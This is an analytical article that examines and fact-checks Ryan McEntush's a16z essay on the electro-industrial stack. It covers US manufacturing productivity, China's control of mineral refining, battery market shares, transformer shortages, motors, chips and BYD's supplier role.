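# Ryan McEntush's essay "The Electro-Industrial Stack Will Move the World"

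## What does the essay argue?

*The Electro-Industrial Stack Will Move the World* is an essay on technology and industrial policy by the American investor Ryan McEntush, published on 25 August 2025 on the website of the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). It is about the technologies that turn electricity into controlled physical work. McEntush wants the United States and its allies to rebuild the industries that make these technologies.

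McEntush is an investing partner on a16z's American Dynamism team and joined the firm from Teleport, a cybersecurity company, according to his a16z profile, *Ryan McEntush*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded a16z in 2009, and it now manages more than $90 billion, according to *a16z 成立新基金* (杨, 2026), a Chinese trade-news item. David Ulevitch and Erin Price-Wright lead many of the firm's hardware and US manufacturing investments through American Dynamism, as a16z explained in August 2026. McEntush is an interested party because a16z has invested in several of the companies he praises.

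Programmers use "stack" to mean a set of technologies in layers, where each layer relies on the ones beneath it. A shopping website, for example, needs a database, which needs an operating system, which needs a physical computer. McEntush applies the word to machines. His electro-industrial stack starts with processed minerals and metals. Above them are batteries, which store energy, and power electronics, which convert, switch and regulate electric power. Motors and actuators turn that power into movement, and software running on high-performance chips controls the whole system. He defines the stack as "the technologies that enable machines to behave like software", meaning that engineers can test, command and revise a machine much as programmers handle a program.

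### The steps of the argument

McEntush begins by arguing that software transformed office work, where databases replaced filing cabinets, but changed physical industry less. Companies that dig, build and move things adopted software for planning and design, but people still did the last step by hand. Manufacturing productivity boomed in the 1990s with information technology and automation, he writes, then levelled off in the mid-2000s as the easy gains ran out and further investment in automation ran into institutional and physical limits. His example is the programmable logic controller, a rugged computer that runs much factory equipment, which he calls "hardly programmable". Such equipment needs custom code and operators with years of unwritten know-how.

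He expects two changes to break the deadlock. One is reasoning models, AI systems that work through a problem in steps before they answer. These shorten the path from what a person wants to what a machine does: "language becomes code, code becomes control, and control drives the machine". The other is electric machinery, whose batteries, power electronics and motors respond to commands more precisely than engines and hydraulics. Engineers can test an electric machine in simulation, update it remotely and use the data it sends back to improve the next version. McEntush describes the result as a closed loop, in which the machine repeatedly senses its surroundings, plans and acts in real time.

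McEntush sums up the idea as a contrast between "software that merely summons a taxi" and "software that takes the wheel". A ride-hailing app matches a passenger with a driver, picks a route and charges a card, all of which is information work. A person still has to drive, so every hour of driving takes an hour of somebody's time, and no update to the app changes that. In a driverless electric taxi, a computer uses cameras and other sensors to detect a cyclist, then sends the power electronics a command to slow down. The power electronics change the current between battery and motor, the motor slows the wheels, and the sensors check whether the car has slowed enough. The operator can simulate the encounter with the cyclist thousands of times and send a better driving program to the whole fleet overnight.

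The example also shows that electric drive and self-driving, which McEntush conflates, are separate. Electric drive makes a vehicle easier to control finely, but a car can drive itself without it. He lists the DARPA Grand Challenges, a US defence agency's contests for driverless vehicles, among the stack's founding breakthroughs, but a diesel Volkswagen won the 2005 race.

McEntush then turns to national power, writing that Americans pioneered many of these technologies but China increasingly dominates both research and production. In minerals, he says China's leverage comes from the midstream, the refining and finishing steps that turn ore into battery chemicals, alloys, magnets and other industrial inputs. Ore is found around the world, so a country that controls refining doesn't need to own most of the mines.

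Refiners hold that position through vertical integration and offtake agreements. A vertically integrated company owns several successive stages of production, such as the mine, the refinery and the battery plant. An offtake agreement is a buyer's long-term commitment to purchase a plant's or mine's output. Lenders want to see a customer before they fund a refinery, because it costs a great deal before it sells anything. McEntush says that Chinese firms signed customers to long offtake agreements, then bought into earlier stages of production to secure raw material. He wants America and its allies to use the same tools, along with subsidies, faster permits and floor-price insurance, which would pay a producer when the market price drops below an agreed level.

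McEntush finally argues that governments and companies must treat the stack as one system, because fixing a single layer only moves the bottleneck. A country with plenty of magnets but no power chips still cannot build an electric drive. BYD, a Chinese carmaker, produces most of these parts itself. He calls for a network of suppliers that can collectively do what BYD does, rather than an American copy of the company.

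The essay's strategic argument can hold without its economic one. Even if AI and electric machines raise productivity only a little, a country that cannot make batteries or drone motors still has a military problem. The promise of an economic boom needs more support, and it depends on the essay's claims about productivity and AI.

### Did factory productivity stall for the reason he gives?

McEntush's dates are about right for labour productivity, which is output per hour of work. ITIF's *US Manufacturing Labor Productivity Growth Has Stagnated* (2026), a think-tank analysis of federal data, puts growth at 3.8% a year from 1987 to 2005 and 0.4% a year from 2005 to 2023. Of 27 industries, only leather tanning and tobacco had faster growth after 2005. The official data can also suggest a later break, in 2010. In *Does the Import Invasion Explain the Disappearance of Productivity Growth* (2026),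 the economists Gordon and Ryu prefer 2005 because manufacturers cut hours more steeply than output in the 2008–09 recession, causing a one-off 8% jump in productivity in 2009–10.

The table shows these figures alongside multifactor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. The price-adjusted rows use Gordon and Ryu's corrections for improvements in product quality.

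| Measure of US manufacturing productivity | Earlier growth per year | Later growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, ITIF | 3.8% (1987–2005) | 0.4% (2005–2023) |
| Output per hour, official data in Gordon and Ryu | 3.3% (1987–2010) | −0.3% (2010–2023) |
| Output per hour, price-adjusted, Gordon and Ryu | 5.1% (1987–2005) | 1.6% (2005–2023) |
| The same without the computer industry | 3.5% (1987–2005) | 1.0% (2005–2023) |
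| Multifactor productivity, Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2.0% (to 2004) | −0.3% (2005–2016) |

Productivity did boom and then stall, but the source of the boom fits McEntush's argument less well. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Trends in manufacturing productivity, 1990–2019* (2021), the computer and electronics industry supplied about 75% of what manufacturing added to the economy's multifactor productivity growth between 1990 and 2007. *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2025) traces nearly all the measured growth since 1987, and the later decline, to a few computer-related industries. This evidence suggests that the boom happened largely in factories that made computers, where each generation of chips performed far better for the price. That is different from factories becoming productive because they had installed computers.

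Even with the computer industry left out, though, Gordon and Ryu find that growth in output per hour slowed by 2.5 percentage points a year. The two results are probably consistent because a factory can raise its output per hour by adding equipment or buying more finished parts, and neither counts as a gain in multifactor productivity. Some of that equipment was presumably the automation McEntush has in mind.

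Measurement error does not seem to explain the stall. Atalay and colleagues argue that official price indexes miss improvements in quality, so official statistics understate annual growth by 1.7 percentage points in durable goods and 0.4 points in nondurable goods. When Gordon and Ryu apply similar corrections, growth after 2010 turns from slightly negative to slightly positive. But growth before 2010 rises by more, so the slowdown increases from 3.6 to 4.1 points.

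Gordon and Ryu blame diminishing returns to research, regulations that steered investment into compliance, and a shortage of skilled workers, all of which resemble the exhausted gains and institutional limits in McEntush's account. But their main cause is import competition, which he leaves out of his explanation of the stall. Imports surged after 2000, domestic sales and profits fell, and firms then cut back on new plant and research. Growth in real investment dropped from 5.0% a year before 2005 to 1.0% after. Across 18 industries, those with the largest rise in import share tended to have the weakest output growth in 2000–2010 (a correlation of −0.69). Gordon and Ryu admit that imports explain only part of the slowdown, which was worse in petroleum, where imports held 5% of the market in 2018, than in apparel, where they held 97%. In a 2024 New York Fed post, *The Mysterious Slowdown in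 U.S. Manufacturing Productivity*, Lashkari and Pearce found the slowdown across industries and firm sizes and thought much of it was still unexplained.

If imports did much of the damage, weak software control of machines was a smaller part of the problem than McEntush suggests, and better control will fix less of it. The same finding helps his case for rebuilding. Some research that Gordon and Ryu review suggests that engineers who lose contact with production also lose the ability to improve it, which is close to what he fears about China. Their evidence on robots is inconclusive, because although the number of industrial robots per 10,000 American manufacturing workers rose from 176 in 2015 to 307 in 2024 with no visible increase in productivity, robots made up only 1.1% of manufacturers' equipment spending in 2021, too little to change overall productivity much either way.

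The boom McEntush predicts has not shown up yet. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), manufacturing output per hour grew 0.5% a year from late 2019 to mid-2026, faster than the 0.1% of the previous business cycle but well below the 2.1% average since 1987. Durable goods, which include machinery and electronics, did better, with a 2.5% gain over the year to the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, manufacturing productivity rose at an annual rate of 0.3%, compared with 3.6% for all nonfarm business, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures are volatile, and fifteen months is a short time to judge a forecast about a decade.

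### Can AI direct machines?

In 2025 McEntush could point to early signs such as Diode, a company that was adding language models to circuit-board design software. The best evidence of progress since then comes from a16z's own newsletter. Keil (2026), in *Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part*, reports that leading models can now produce computer-aided design (CAD) files, lay out custom circuit boards, find off-the-shelf parts and describe how to assemble them. He asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI to help him build an interactive desk lamp. From that trial and other people's, he concluded that models by themselves are not quite ready for serious hardware engineering. He expects superhuman hardware engineers soon, perhaps very soon.

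Even then, Keil argues, they will have a lot left to do, because information gets lost when someone turns a digital design into a physical object, and again when someone measures the object for the computer. His clearest example is a metal bracket. After an engineer draws one, a machinist has to translate the drawing into instructions for a computer-controlled cutting machine, and choose the block of metal, the clamps, the tools and the order of the cuts. Different machinists make different choices, and the process introduces errors.

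Assembly adds another loss. Keil notes that parts can each pass inspection and still fail to fit together, because every part has a tolerance, the amount by which its size may differ from the drawing. Suppose ten plates, each accurate to within 0.1 mm, must slide into a slot with 0.5 mm to spare. If their errors are independent, they largely cancel, and the typical worst total is about 0.1 × √10, or 0.32 mm, which fits. If one worn tool made all ten plates 0.1 mm too thick, the stack is 1 mm over and jams, even though the CAD file looks the same in both cases.

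Keil writes about designing and making hardware, while McEntush also writes about running it, so Keil's article does not refute the essay. But the cutting machine is an awkward example for McEntush. It already runs on code, and it still needs the machinist because the code does not capture how this block of titanium will behave under this tool. AI has greatly strengthened McEntush's first link, from language to code. The link from code to control holds best where engineers have already made the surroundings predictable. His closed loops partly address this, since a machine with good sensors can correct its errors as it works, provided the sensors can measure what is going wrong. McEntush treats AI throughout as a source of productivity and national power and does not discuss the safety of handing control to autonomous systems.

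### Is the stack inevitable?

In the central part of his essay, headed "The Electro-Industrial Stack Is Inevitable", McEntush describes what the new machines can do, names products that already contain the parts, and forecasts that autonomous systems will take charge of physical work in the 2020s. The claim of inevitability isn't wild, but he asserts it in this section without giving adoption rates or cost trends, or considering how the forecast might fail. A few paragraphs earlier, he explains that institutional and physical limits stopped the previous wave of automation, and nothing in the essay shows that those limits have gone.

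It also seems to conflict with his ending, where he warns that "We can't wait for this to self-assemble". The most sensible way to reconcile the two is to read him as saying that the technology will spread somewhere whatever Americans do, but that who makes it is undecided. The scale of Chinese production supports this reading, as does his final line, about ensuring that the stack "moves on our terms". But then the "productivity boom and industrial renaissance" he promises is not inevitable for the United States, because it depends on permits, finance, skilled workers and new factories, which he says have been missing.

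## What are the five layers, and do the essay's figures hold up?

McEntush describes a different supply problem in each layer of the stack and proposes remedies for each. Most of his figures were about right in August 2025. His clearest errors are overstating BYD's share of the battery market and greatly understating the number of distribution transformers in the United States.

### Minerals and metals

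Lithium ore has to be refined before a battery factory can use it. To turn spodumene, a lithium-bearing mineral, into the lithium hydroxide used in batteries, a refinery roasts it, leaches out the lithium, purifies the solution and crystallises the product. Rare earths are harder to refine because they are chemically so alike that a plant has to separate them with solvents, often over hundreds of stages, as McEntush and Price-Wright explain in *It's Time to Mine* (2025), which makes the essay's case on minerals more fully.

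Refiners have more bargaining power than mines because they can often switch between mines, while a mine with no refinery in its own country has to sell abroad. According to *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026), an analysis by the Climate Leadership Council, a US policy group, China holds more than 90% of the world's capacity to refine rare earths for magnets and made 94% of permanent magnets in 2024. In October 2025 China announced controls on certain foreign-made products containing rare earths refined in China. It has since paused those controls, but they still support McEntush's claim about the midstream, at least for rare earths.

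His remedy is a new kind of mining company. Small exploration firms, known as juniors, take risks but lack money, and the large miners that have money avoid untried technology. Some mines still run core tasks on spreadsheets, clipboards and Windows XP. McEntush and Price-Wright want an American "mining champion" that owns both mine and refinery and runs them with its own software. Data from the refinery would help the company decide what to dig, and the refinery would never run short of ore, a problem they say causes many midstream projects to fail. a16z has backed KoBold Metals, an exploration company that McEntush cites as a model.

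Their main example, Ganfeng Lithium, shows a weakness in the plan. Ganfeng began as a Chinese refiner and then bought into mines to secure raw material, as they recommend, but it lost more than 75% of its market value when lithium prices fell. Owning every stage protects a company from an ore shortage, but a low lithium price still hurts the whole business. Better software can cut costs, though perhaps not by enough for a company to survive a long slump.

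A price floor deals with that risk more directly. In May 2025, McEntush and Price-Wright asked the government for grants, loan guarantees, offtake agreements and tax credits, and in August McEntush added floor-price insurance. The US government had already tried this in July, when the Defense Department guaranteed MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass rare-earth mine in California, $110 per kilogram for ten years for neodymium-praseodymium, the main rare-earth ingredient in magnets. If the market price is $70, the government pays the other $40. The department also agreed to ensure that a planned magnet factory has buyers for its whole output. The government went further than McEntush's proposals by taking stakes in companies. The Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of MP Materials' preferred stock, and later that year the Energy Department took a 5% stake in the mining company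 Lithium Americas.

### Batteries

When a lithium-ion battery charges, lithium ions move from one electrode to the other. When it discharges, they move back, and electrons flow through the outside circuit to run the machine. Manufacturers make the electrodes by coating thin metal foil, and small flaws in the coating ruin cells. If a new factory gets 70 good cells from materials for 100, it spends 43% more on materials per good cell than a factory with no waste, and margins in the business are already thin.

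Northvolt, the Swedish company that Europe hoped would rival Asian battery makers, never mastered this at scale. BMW cancelled a €2 billion order in 2024 after delays, and Northvolt filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025. Lyten, a Californian battery company, agreed that August to buy most of what remained. McEntush recommends offtake agreements for batteries as well as minerals, but Northvolt's history is a reason not to rely on them too heavily, because buyers can back out if the plant doesn't deliver. His other proposal, to bring in experienced manufacturers, fits the problem better. He points to Panasonic, whose decades of experience helped Tesla's first Gigafactory reach competitive yields much faster than Tesla could have alone.

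McEntush credits the Chinese company CATL with about 40% of the world's electric-vehicle batteries and BYD with about 20%. The South Korean firm SNE Research put their shares at 38.1% and 16.9% for January to October 2025, according to ChinaEVHome's *Global EV Battery Installations Hit 933.5 GWh in Jan–Oct 2025* (2025). Its figures for the same months of 2026 were 38.4% and 15.6%, according to 新浪汽车's *全球EV电池市场* (2026), a Chinese news item. These data support his figure for CATL, but his figure for BYD was too high, and BYD's share has since fallen.

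BYD's lost share went mostly to other Chinese companies. The seven Chinese firms in the top ten together held 73.6% of the market in those months of 2026, up 3.2 percentage points in a year, while the share of South Korea's three suppliers fell 4 points to 12%. McEntush also expected battery makers to keep moving from high-nickel chemistries to lithium iron phosphate, where Chinese firms are strongest. They did, and lithium iron phosphate's share rose from 52.2% to 57.3% in the year to January–August 2026, according to *글로벌 EV 배터리 19.7% 성장⋯中 7개사 점유율 73.3%* (황, 2026), a Korean report of SNE's data.

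The energy news site Canary Media reports that American battery capacity is growing quickly but still cannot match China on price or volume, and China makes roughly 80% of the world's lithium-ion cells. McEntush wants the United States to be able to make hundreds of gigawatt-hours of batteries a year. North American vehicles used only 96.2 GWh in the first ten months of 2026, an annual rate of about 115 GWh and down 20.6% from the same period a year earlier. Factories on the scale he wants would need large orders from grid storage, exports or a revival in electric-car sales.

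### Power electronics

A battery supplies direct current, which flows one way, but most vehicle motors need alternating current that changes with their speed. An inverter produces it by switching the battery's current on and off thousands of times a second. Each switch wastes a little energy as heat, so the power lost to switching is roughly the energy lost per cycle times the number of cycles per second.

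Silicon carbide and gallium nitride reduce that loss. They are wide-bandgap semiconductors, meaning that an electron in them needs about three times as much energy as in silicon before it can carry current. As a result, they withstand a much stronger electric field, so a thinner layer can block the same voltage. The thinner layer has less resistance, and the device can switch faster without overheating. Silicon carbide suits car inverters and fast chargers, while gallium nitride is common in compact chargers and radar.

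McEntush believes the United States still leads in designing these devices but worries about China's control of gallium and its new factories. Wolfspeed, the American pioneer of silicon carbide, was in bankruptcy when he wrote, but it emerged in September 2025 with about 70% less debt. Lower interest payments give the company time, though it still faces the Chinese competition he described.

His most ambitious proposal is to replace ordinary transformers with solid-state ones. A transformer changes the voltage of alternating current using two coils wound on a steel core. The current in one coil creates a changing magnetic field, which produces a voltage in the other, and the ratio of turns in the coils sets the ratio of voltages. How big the core must be depends on the frequency:

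V ≈ 4.44 × f × N × A × B

Here V is the voltage, f the frequency, N the number of turns, A the cross-section of the core and B the peak strength of the magnetic field in it. If the frequency rises from the American grid's 60 cycles a second to 6,000 and everything else stays constant, the core needs only a hundredth of the cross-section. A solid-state transformer uses fast switches to raise the frequency, passes the current through a small core and then converts it back. In practice the reduction in size is smaller, because cores heat up more at high frequency and the switches need cooling. The grid operator also gets a device that software can control.

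Solid-state transformers can also avoid grain-oriented electrical steel, the special steel in conventional cores. Thomas, Boucher and Mendrek-Laske report in *Transformer troubles*, an article for the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie, that the United States has only one domestic supplier of this steel. But an ordinary transformer is already highly efficient, has few or no moving parts and can run for decades on a pole. McEntush does not show that solid-state versions can match it on cost or lifespan. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University suggest simpler ways to stretch supply, including standard designs that make transformers interchangeable.

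### Where the transformer figures come from

Power transformers handle high voltages at power stations and substations. Distribution transformers are smaller, often mounted on poles, and lower the voltage for homes and businesses. McEntush's figures for both closely match those in Wood Mackenzie's *Power transformers and distribution transformers will face supply deficits* and the article by Thomas and colleagues. The best government check is *Distribution Transformer Demand*, a November 2024 study by the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL).

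| McEntush's figure | What the sources give | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The US imports 80% of its power transformers | The same, as a Wood Mackenzie estimate for 2025 | Confirmed, as an estimate |
| It imports 50% of its distribution transformers | The same from Wood Mackenzie; mostly domestic production, according to NREL | Disputed |
| Demand for some power transformers has tripled since 2020 | Up 116% for power transformers and 274% for generator step-up units since 2019 | Broadly confirmed |
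| Some prices are up 95% | Up 78–95% for distribution transformers since 2019 | Confirmed |
| The US has 40 million distribution transformers | 60–80 million, according to NREL | Disputed, probably a misreading |
| Over half are past a 33-year service life | About 55% are over 33 years old and "approaching end of life" | Age confirmed, service life disputed |

The 40 million figure seems to come from a misreading of an ambiguous sentence. Thomas and colleagues wrote that 55% of distribution transformers were over 33 years old and added "around 40 million units" in brackets, which could mean either the old ones or all of them. Since 55% of a national total of 60–80 million is 33–44 million, the number in brackets must refer only to the old transformers. On 14 August 2025, Transformer Technology's *Aging Grid and Demand Spike Expose Gaps in US Transformer Market* gave it as the national total,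 and McEntush's essay contained the same mistake eleven days later.

The mistake understates his case, because just over half of 40 million is far fewer old transformers than NREL estimates. His use of "service life" overstates it. *The Aging Transformer Fleet*, an article in the trade magazine Reliamag, says transformers designed for 30 to 40 years routinely last 40, 50 or more than 60. NREL modelled the transformers' ages, partly from the age of American buildings, because it had no national register to consult.

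The sources may disagree on distribution imports because NREL relied on a 2023 market study, and imports could have grown by 2025. The Climate Leadership Council repeated the 80% and 50% figures in November 2026, but it took them from Wood Mackenzie, so it is not an independent check.

The US buys most of its imported transformers from friendly countries. The Climate Leadership Council calculates that Mexico alone supplies 34% of US transformer imports by value. China supplied 3% in the year to June 2026, according to *US executive order targets Chinese grid hardware* (2026) by the energy research firm Rystad Energy. Chinese materials and parts inside transformers from other countries could still be a weak point.

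The shortage is real, though forecasts of its size vary. Wood Mackenzie estimated that supply of power transformers would fall 30% short of demand in 2025. The Johns Hopkins researchers expect a shortfall of almost 15% over the next four years if electricity demand stays high, and about 25% if a trade disruption also cuts off materials. They expect enough transformers if demand grows only modestly. Data centres could cause up to two-thirds of the expected shortage of grid equipment.

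### The order on Chinese grid equipment

On 26 August 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14421, which restricts foreign equipment on the high-voltage grid. The order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (Federal Register, 2026), covers power stations and transmission lines of 69,000 volts or more, but not local distribution. It bars new purchases and installations of equipment when the energy secretary finds that the equipment poses an undue risk and involves a supplier that a hostile government controls or has jurisdiction over. The detailed rules are due by 24 December 2026.

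Rystad Energy finds that the order threatens batteries far more than transformers. China supplied 50% of US lithium-ion battery imports by value in the year to June 2026, compared with 15% from South Korea and 13% from Japan. *Trump grid order likely to cause energy storage delays, cancellations* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF expects the order to delay or cancel storage projects. Developers might solve part of the problem by buying batteries without control systems and adding American control systems, Canary Media reports.

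BloombergNEF thinks inverters are exposed as well, but Rystad points out that China's inverter exports to the United States fell 34% between 2022 and 2025, as a US tax credit drew assembly to American factories. This supports McEntush's view that subsidies have to accompany trade barriers. He also warned that tariffs and bans often just move Chinese production to other countries. The December rules could test that warning, because a broad definition of Chinese control might also exclude some factories in South Korea and Mexico.

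### Motors and actuators

In an electric motor, current in fixed coils creates a rotating magnetic field that turns the rotor. An actuator uses that motion to move or hold something, such as a robot's elbow or a missile's fin. In a permanent-magnet motor, the rotor carries magnets, usually made of neodymium, iron and boron. They supply a strong field without using current, so the motor can be small, light and efficient. McEntush lists four ways to avoid rare earths, each with a drawback.

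| Design | How the rotor works without rare earths | What the design gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | The rotating field induces currents in the rotor, which create its own field | Efficiency |
| Wound-field | Current in a coil turns the rotor into an electromagnet | Simplicity and easy cooling |
| Switched-reluctance | Steel teeth on the rotor swing into line with whichever coils are on | Simple control |
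| Ferrite magnet | Cheaper, weaker magnets replace the rare-earth ones | Performance |

Carmakers can accept these drawbacks. BMW and Renault already sell cars with wound-field motors, and Tesla used induction motors before it switched to permanent magnets for efficiency. A small drone can tolerate them less because its motors have to lift their own weight. McEntush considers drone motors the most urgent shortage in this layer, since buyers still get them overwhelmingly from China. He wants the United States to make its own, along with their gearboxes, bearings and position sensors.

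His concern about magnets was well founded. The Climate Leadership Council notes that when China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in 2025, shipments to the United States fell sharply and shortages disrupted American production lines. In December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new foreign-made drone models and key components, including motors, though it later exempted some. The ban should bring more customers to American motor factories, which will still need magnets.

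### Compute

AI chips supply the computing power in the stack. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, so a war or blockade around Taiwan could cut off the American supply. McEntush defines the leading edge as the 2 to 4 nanometre class, a label for the newest manufacturing generations. He wants an "American TSMC" and plants for advanced packaging, which joins processors to fast memory.

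McEntush somewhat overstates TSMC's reluctance to build abroad. Its first Arizona factory began making 4-nanometre chips, which count as leading-edge by his definition, in late 2024, and in March 2025 the company raised its planned American investment to $165 billion. But it develops its newest processes in Taiwan, and at first it had to send chips made in Arizona there for advanced packaging.

McEntush left open whether Intel could become the American TSMC. Three days before his essay appeared, the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel. In October 2025 the company announced that a new Arizona factory was producing chips with 18A, its most advanced process. That met part of his demand, an American-owned factory at the leading edge. The harder part is winning outside customers, because TSMC's business is making chips that other companies design, and Intel has mostly made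 its own.

On exports, McEntush correctly cites a 15% levy on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market. Nvidia had agreed that month to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for export licences. The policy soon changed, and in December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a 25% cut.

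Chinese companies could also legally use better chips without importing them, by renting time on Nvidia hardware in foreign data centres. McEntush mentions grey markets but not this route. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in November 2026 that, since the 19th of that month, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

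## Does mastering one electric product help a company make others?

McEntush can treat five industries as one stack only if skill in making one electric product carries over to others. Otherwise, the stack is closer to a list of industries that happen to supply the same machines. If a good battery maker can learn to build good cars and drones, a country that loses its battery industry may well lose its car and drone industries too.

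### BYD and DJI's drones

The main example in McEntush's essay is BYD, which began as a battery maker, became one of the world's largest producers of electric cars, and now also makes buses, trains, cargo ships and industrial equipment. He thinks BYD was able to expand into so many products because they share the same core technologies. He adds that "by some accounts" BYD supplies more than half of DJI's drones. DJI is the Chinese company that leads the civilian drone market.

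BYD does supply DJI, but company filings and brokers' reports do not confirm the figure. It does so mainly through BYD Electronic, a listed subsidiary that grew out of its phone-parts division. Geng (2021) writes in a Chinese broker's report, *科技硬件制造平台型公司，消费电子/汽车电子/新型智能硬件多点开花*, that BYD Electronic entered DJI's core supply chain in 2020 because of its precision manufacturing and contract assembly. Another broker's report, *EMS 底蕴拓展 AIDC* (Yang and Liu, 2025), lists DJI as a main customer of a segment that also covers AI servers, game hardware, 3D printers and robots. The whole segment's revenue was about 7.2 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, or 8.94% of BYD Electronic's total (*二零二五年中期報告*, 2025).

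McEntush's figure probably does not refer to batteries. Sanrui Intelligent's *关于南昌三瑞智能科技股份有限公司首次公开发行股票并在创业板上市申请文件的审核问询函的回复* (2025), a stock-exchange filing by a Chinese maker of drone motors, reports that DJI makes its own motors and speed controllers and that BYD's only role in drone propulsion is supplying batteries. Based on the filing's figures, BYD sold about 1 billion yuan of drone batteries in 2024, an eighth of the market. If DJI's share of battery demand matches its 43% share of the other propulsion parts, all of BYD's drone battery sales would cover less than a third of what DJI needs. The figure is more plausible if it refers to assembly, but in that case the skill that took BYD into drones came from making phones, not batteries or cars.

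BYD's businesses also helped each other financially, apart from any shared technology. BYD Electronic's car-parts business has grown quickly, but Yang and Liu estimate that over 80% of its revenue comes from BYD. In 2019, when BYD was struggling to survive, BYD Electronic's net profit of 1.6 billion yuan equalled 99% of the group's. A company with the same engineers but no guaranteed customer or profitable phone business might have failed.

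### Why he doesn't want an "American BYD"

Tesla is the essay's American model. McEntush credits it with bringing the future forward by nearly a decade, because it combined software, electric drive and networked sensors in both its cars and its factories. He still prefers a network of suppliers, because without one a hardware company has to make its own parts, even when that is a bad strategy, and hits bottlenecks when it tries to grow.

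McEntush (2026) develops this idea in a second essay, *Everything is Computer*, published on 7 January 2026. He argues that phones, cars, drones and robots are variations on one design, and he divides their production into three levels. The lowest level consists of cheap standard parts such as diodes, magnets and windings. Specialist firms turn these into tested subsystems such as inverters, motors and battery packs, and other companies combine the subsystems into products. He calls the specialists the "modular middle" and says the United States largely lacks them.

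The old car industry also had specialists, such as Bosch and ZF, which designed subsystems for many carmakers. But those subsystems suited only cars, so production volumes stayed limited. Phone parts have spread much further. The accelerometers used to rotate a phone's screen now stabilise drones, and lithium-ion cells perfected for phones made electric cars practical.

McEntush's best-known example is Xiaomi, a Chinese phone company whose $40,000 electric sedan impressed the YouTube reviewer Marques Brownlee in December 2025. McEntush writes that a company that makes phones on a global scale already understands batteries, sensors, cooling and mass production, and that to build electric cars "it doesn't need much more than that". This is an overstatement, since Xiaomi planned to invest $10 billion over ten years when it announced its car business in 2021. Xiaomi also buys battery cells from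 CATL and BYD, which supports his case for specialist suppliers more than his claim that phone skills are nearly enough.

McEntush uses SpaceX as an example of how a company should choose what to make. It builds its own engines, tanks and custom flight electronics because no supplier could meet its schedules, but it buys power chips from STMicro and modems from Samsung. Because SpaceX designs its own subsystems, it can credibly threaten to replace a poor supplier. Most start-ups can't do that. They struggle to find suppliers willing to build prototypes with them, so they take on too much production too early and lose speed and focus. McEntush says national success can't depend on finding "a hundred more Elons".

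McEntush's account of Tesla in China is good evidence that manufacturing skill belongs partly to suppliers. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in under a year, and the plant now makes half of Tesla's cars. To win Tesla's business, CATL and other local firms had to meet its standards for quality, speed and scale, and they could then use what they had learned for other customers. McEntush wants the United States to reverse the roles by inviting foreign manufacturers to bring their production networks to America, so that local firms can learn from them.

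### What changed between the two essays

In August 2025, McEntush put minerals first and described China's control of refining as the real source of leverage. By January 2026, he thought upstream materials and basic components were mostly "increasingly available" and the main gap was in subsystems. *Big Ideas 2026* (Price-Wright, McEntush and colleagues, 2025) argues that when AI moves into factories and infrastructure, the advantage shifts from standalone software to complete systems.

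The new emphasis makes sense for diodes and ordinary battery chemicals, which companies can buy cheaply in normal times. It is harder to defend for rare earths after the magnet shortages of 2025, because a supplier country can easily cut off materials that are normally easy to buy. Filling the missing middle would not remove that risk.

McEntush also became more cautious about subsidies. In the first essay, he recommends targeted subsidies for minerals and batteries. In the second, he warns that lax subsidies can entrench incumbents or suppress competition, and that a policy that rewards "presence rather than world-class performance" will produce lethargic firms. The two positions are compatible if the government stops paying companies that fall behind on cost or quality, but he doesn't say how the government would measure this or who would decide.

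### Do drones and cars need the same skills?

A commenter on Noahpinion, economics writer Noah Smith's blog, objected that drones and cars need very different power electronics. The commenter wrote that the biggest drones draw a few kilowatts at 12 to 50 volts, while a performance car can draw up to a megawatt at 800 volts, so building one takes "a different skill set" from building the other.

Electric current equals power divided by voltage, so the gap is easy to calculate. The table also includes an ordinary electric car and a future data-centre rack. a16z's *The Machine Age Fund* predicts one-megawatt racks within three years, and BYD Electronic is working with Nvidia on 800-volt supplies for data centres.

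| Machine | Power | Voltage | Current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large drone | 2 kW | 50 V | 40 A |
| Ordinary electric car | 150 kW | 400 V | 375 A |
| Performance electric car | 1 MW | 800 V | 1,250 A |
| Future data-centre rack | 1 MW | 800 V | 1,250 A |

The performance car draws about 31 times as much current as the drone. Heat in a given wire rises with the square of the current, so the same wire would produce almost 1,000 times as much heat. The car therefore needs much thicker conductors and better cooling. The car's higher voltage also requires more insulation and switches that can block that voltage, often made of silicon carbide, whereas a 50-volt drone can use ordinary silicon.

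But the commenter picked two extremes. Sanrui Intelligent sells drone speed controllers rated from 6 to 400 amps, so its largest could carry the current of the ordinary car in the table, though not necessarily at the car's voltage. The table's last two rows also support McEntush's argument, because a company that can handle a megawatt at 800 volts in a car has relevant experience for data centres. BYD Electronic is trying to expand into data centres, and Nvidia has certified some of its power and cooling products. In October 2025, though, investors were still waiting for substantial orders, according to Yang and Liu.

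Other companies' records are mixed. Sanrui Intelligent says that battery makers and drone-motor makers stay out of each other's markets because the technical gap is too large. It had reason to say so because the stock exchange had asked whether makers of electric-car drive systems might enter its market. The exchange also noted that some of those makers were already developing motors with manufacturers of vertical-takeoff electric aircraft. These aircraft need far more power than a camera drone, so the car companies have less to relearn to make motors for them.

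Sanrui's history suggests that even closely related products take time to master. It started with drone motors in 2009 and later added speed controllers, but it relied on outside manufacturers for many of them, making only 51% itself in the first half of 2025. Its robot-motor sales are small and a falling share of revenue, though the share fell partly because its drone business more than doubled between 2022 and 2024.

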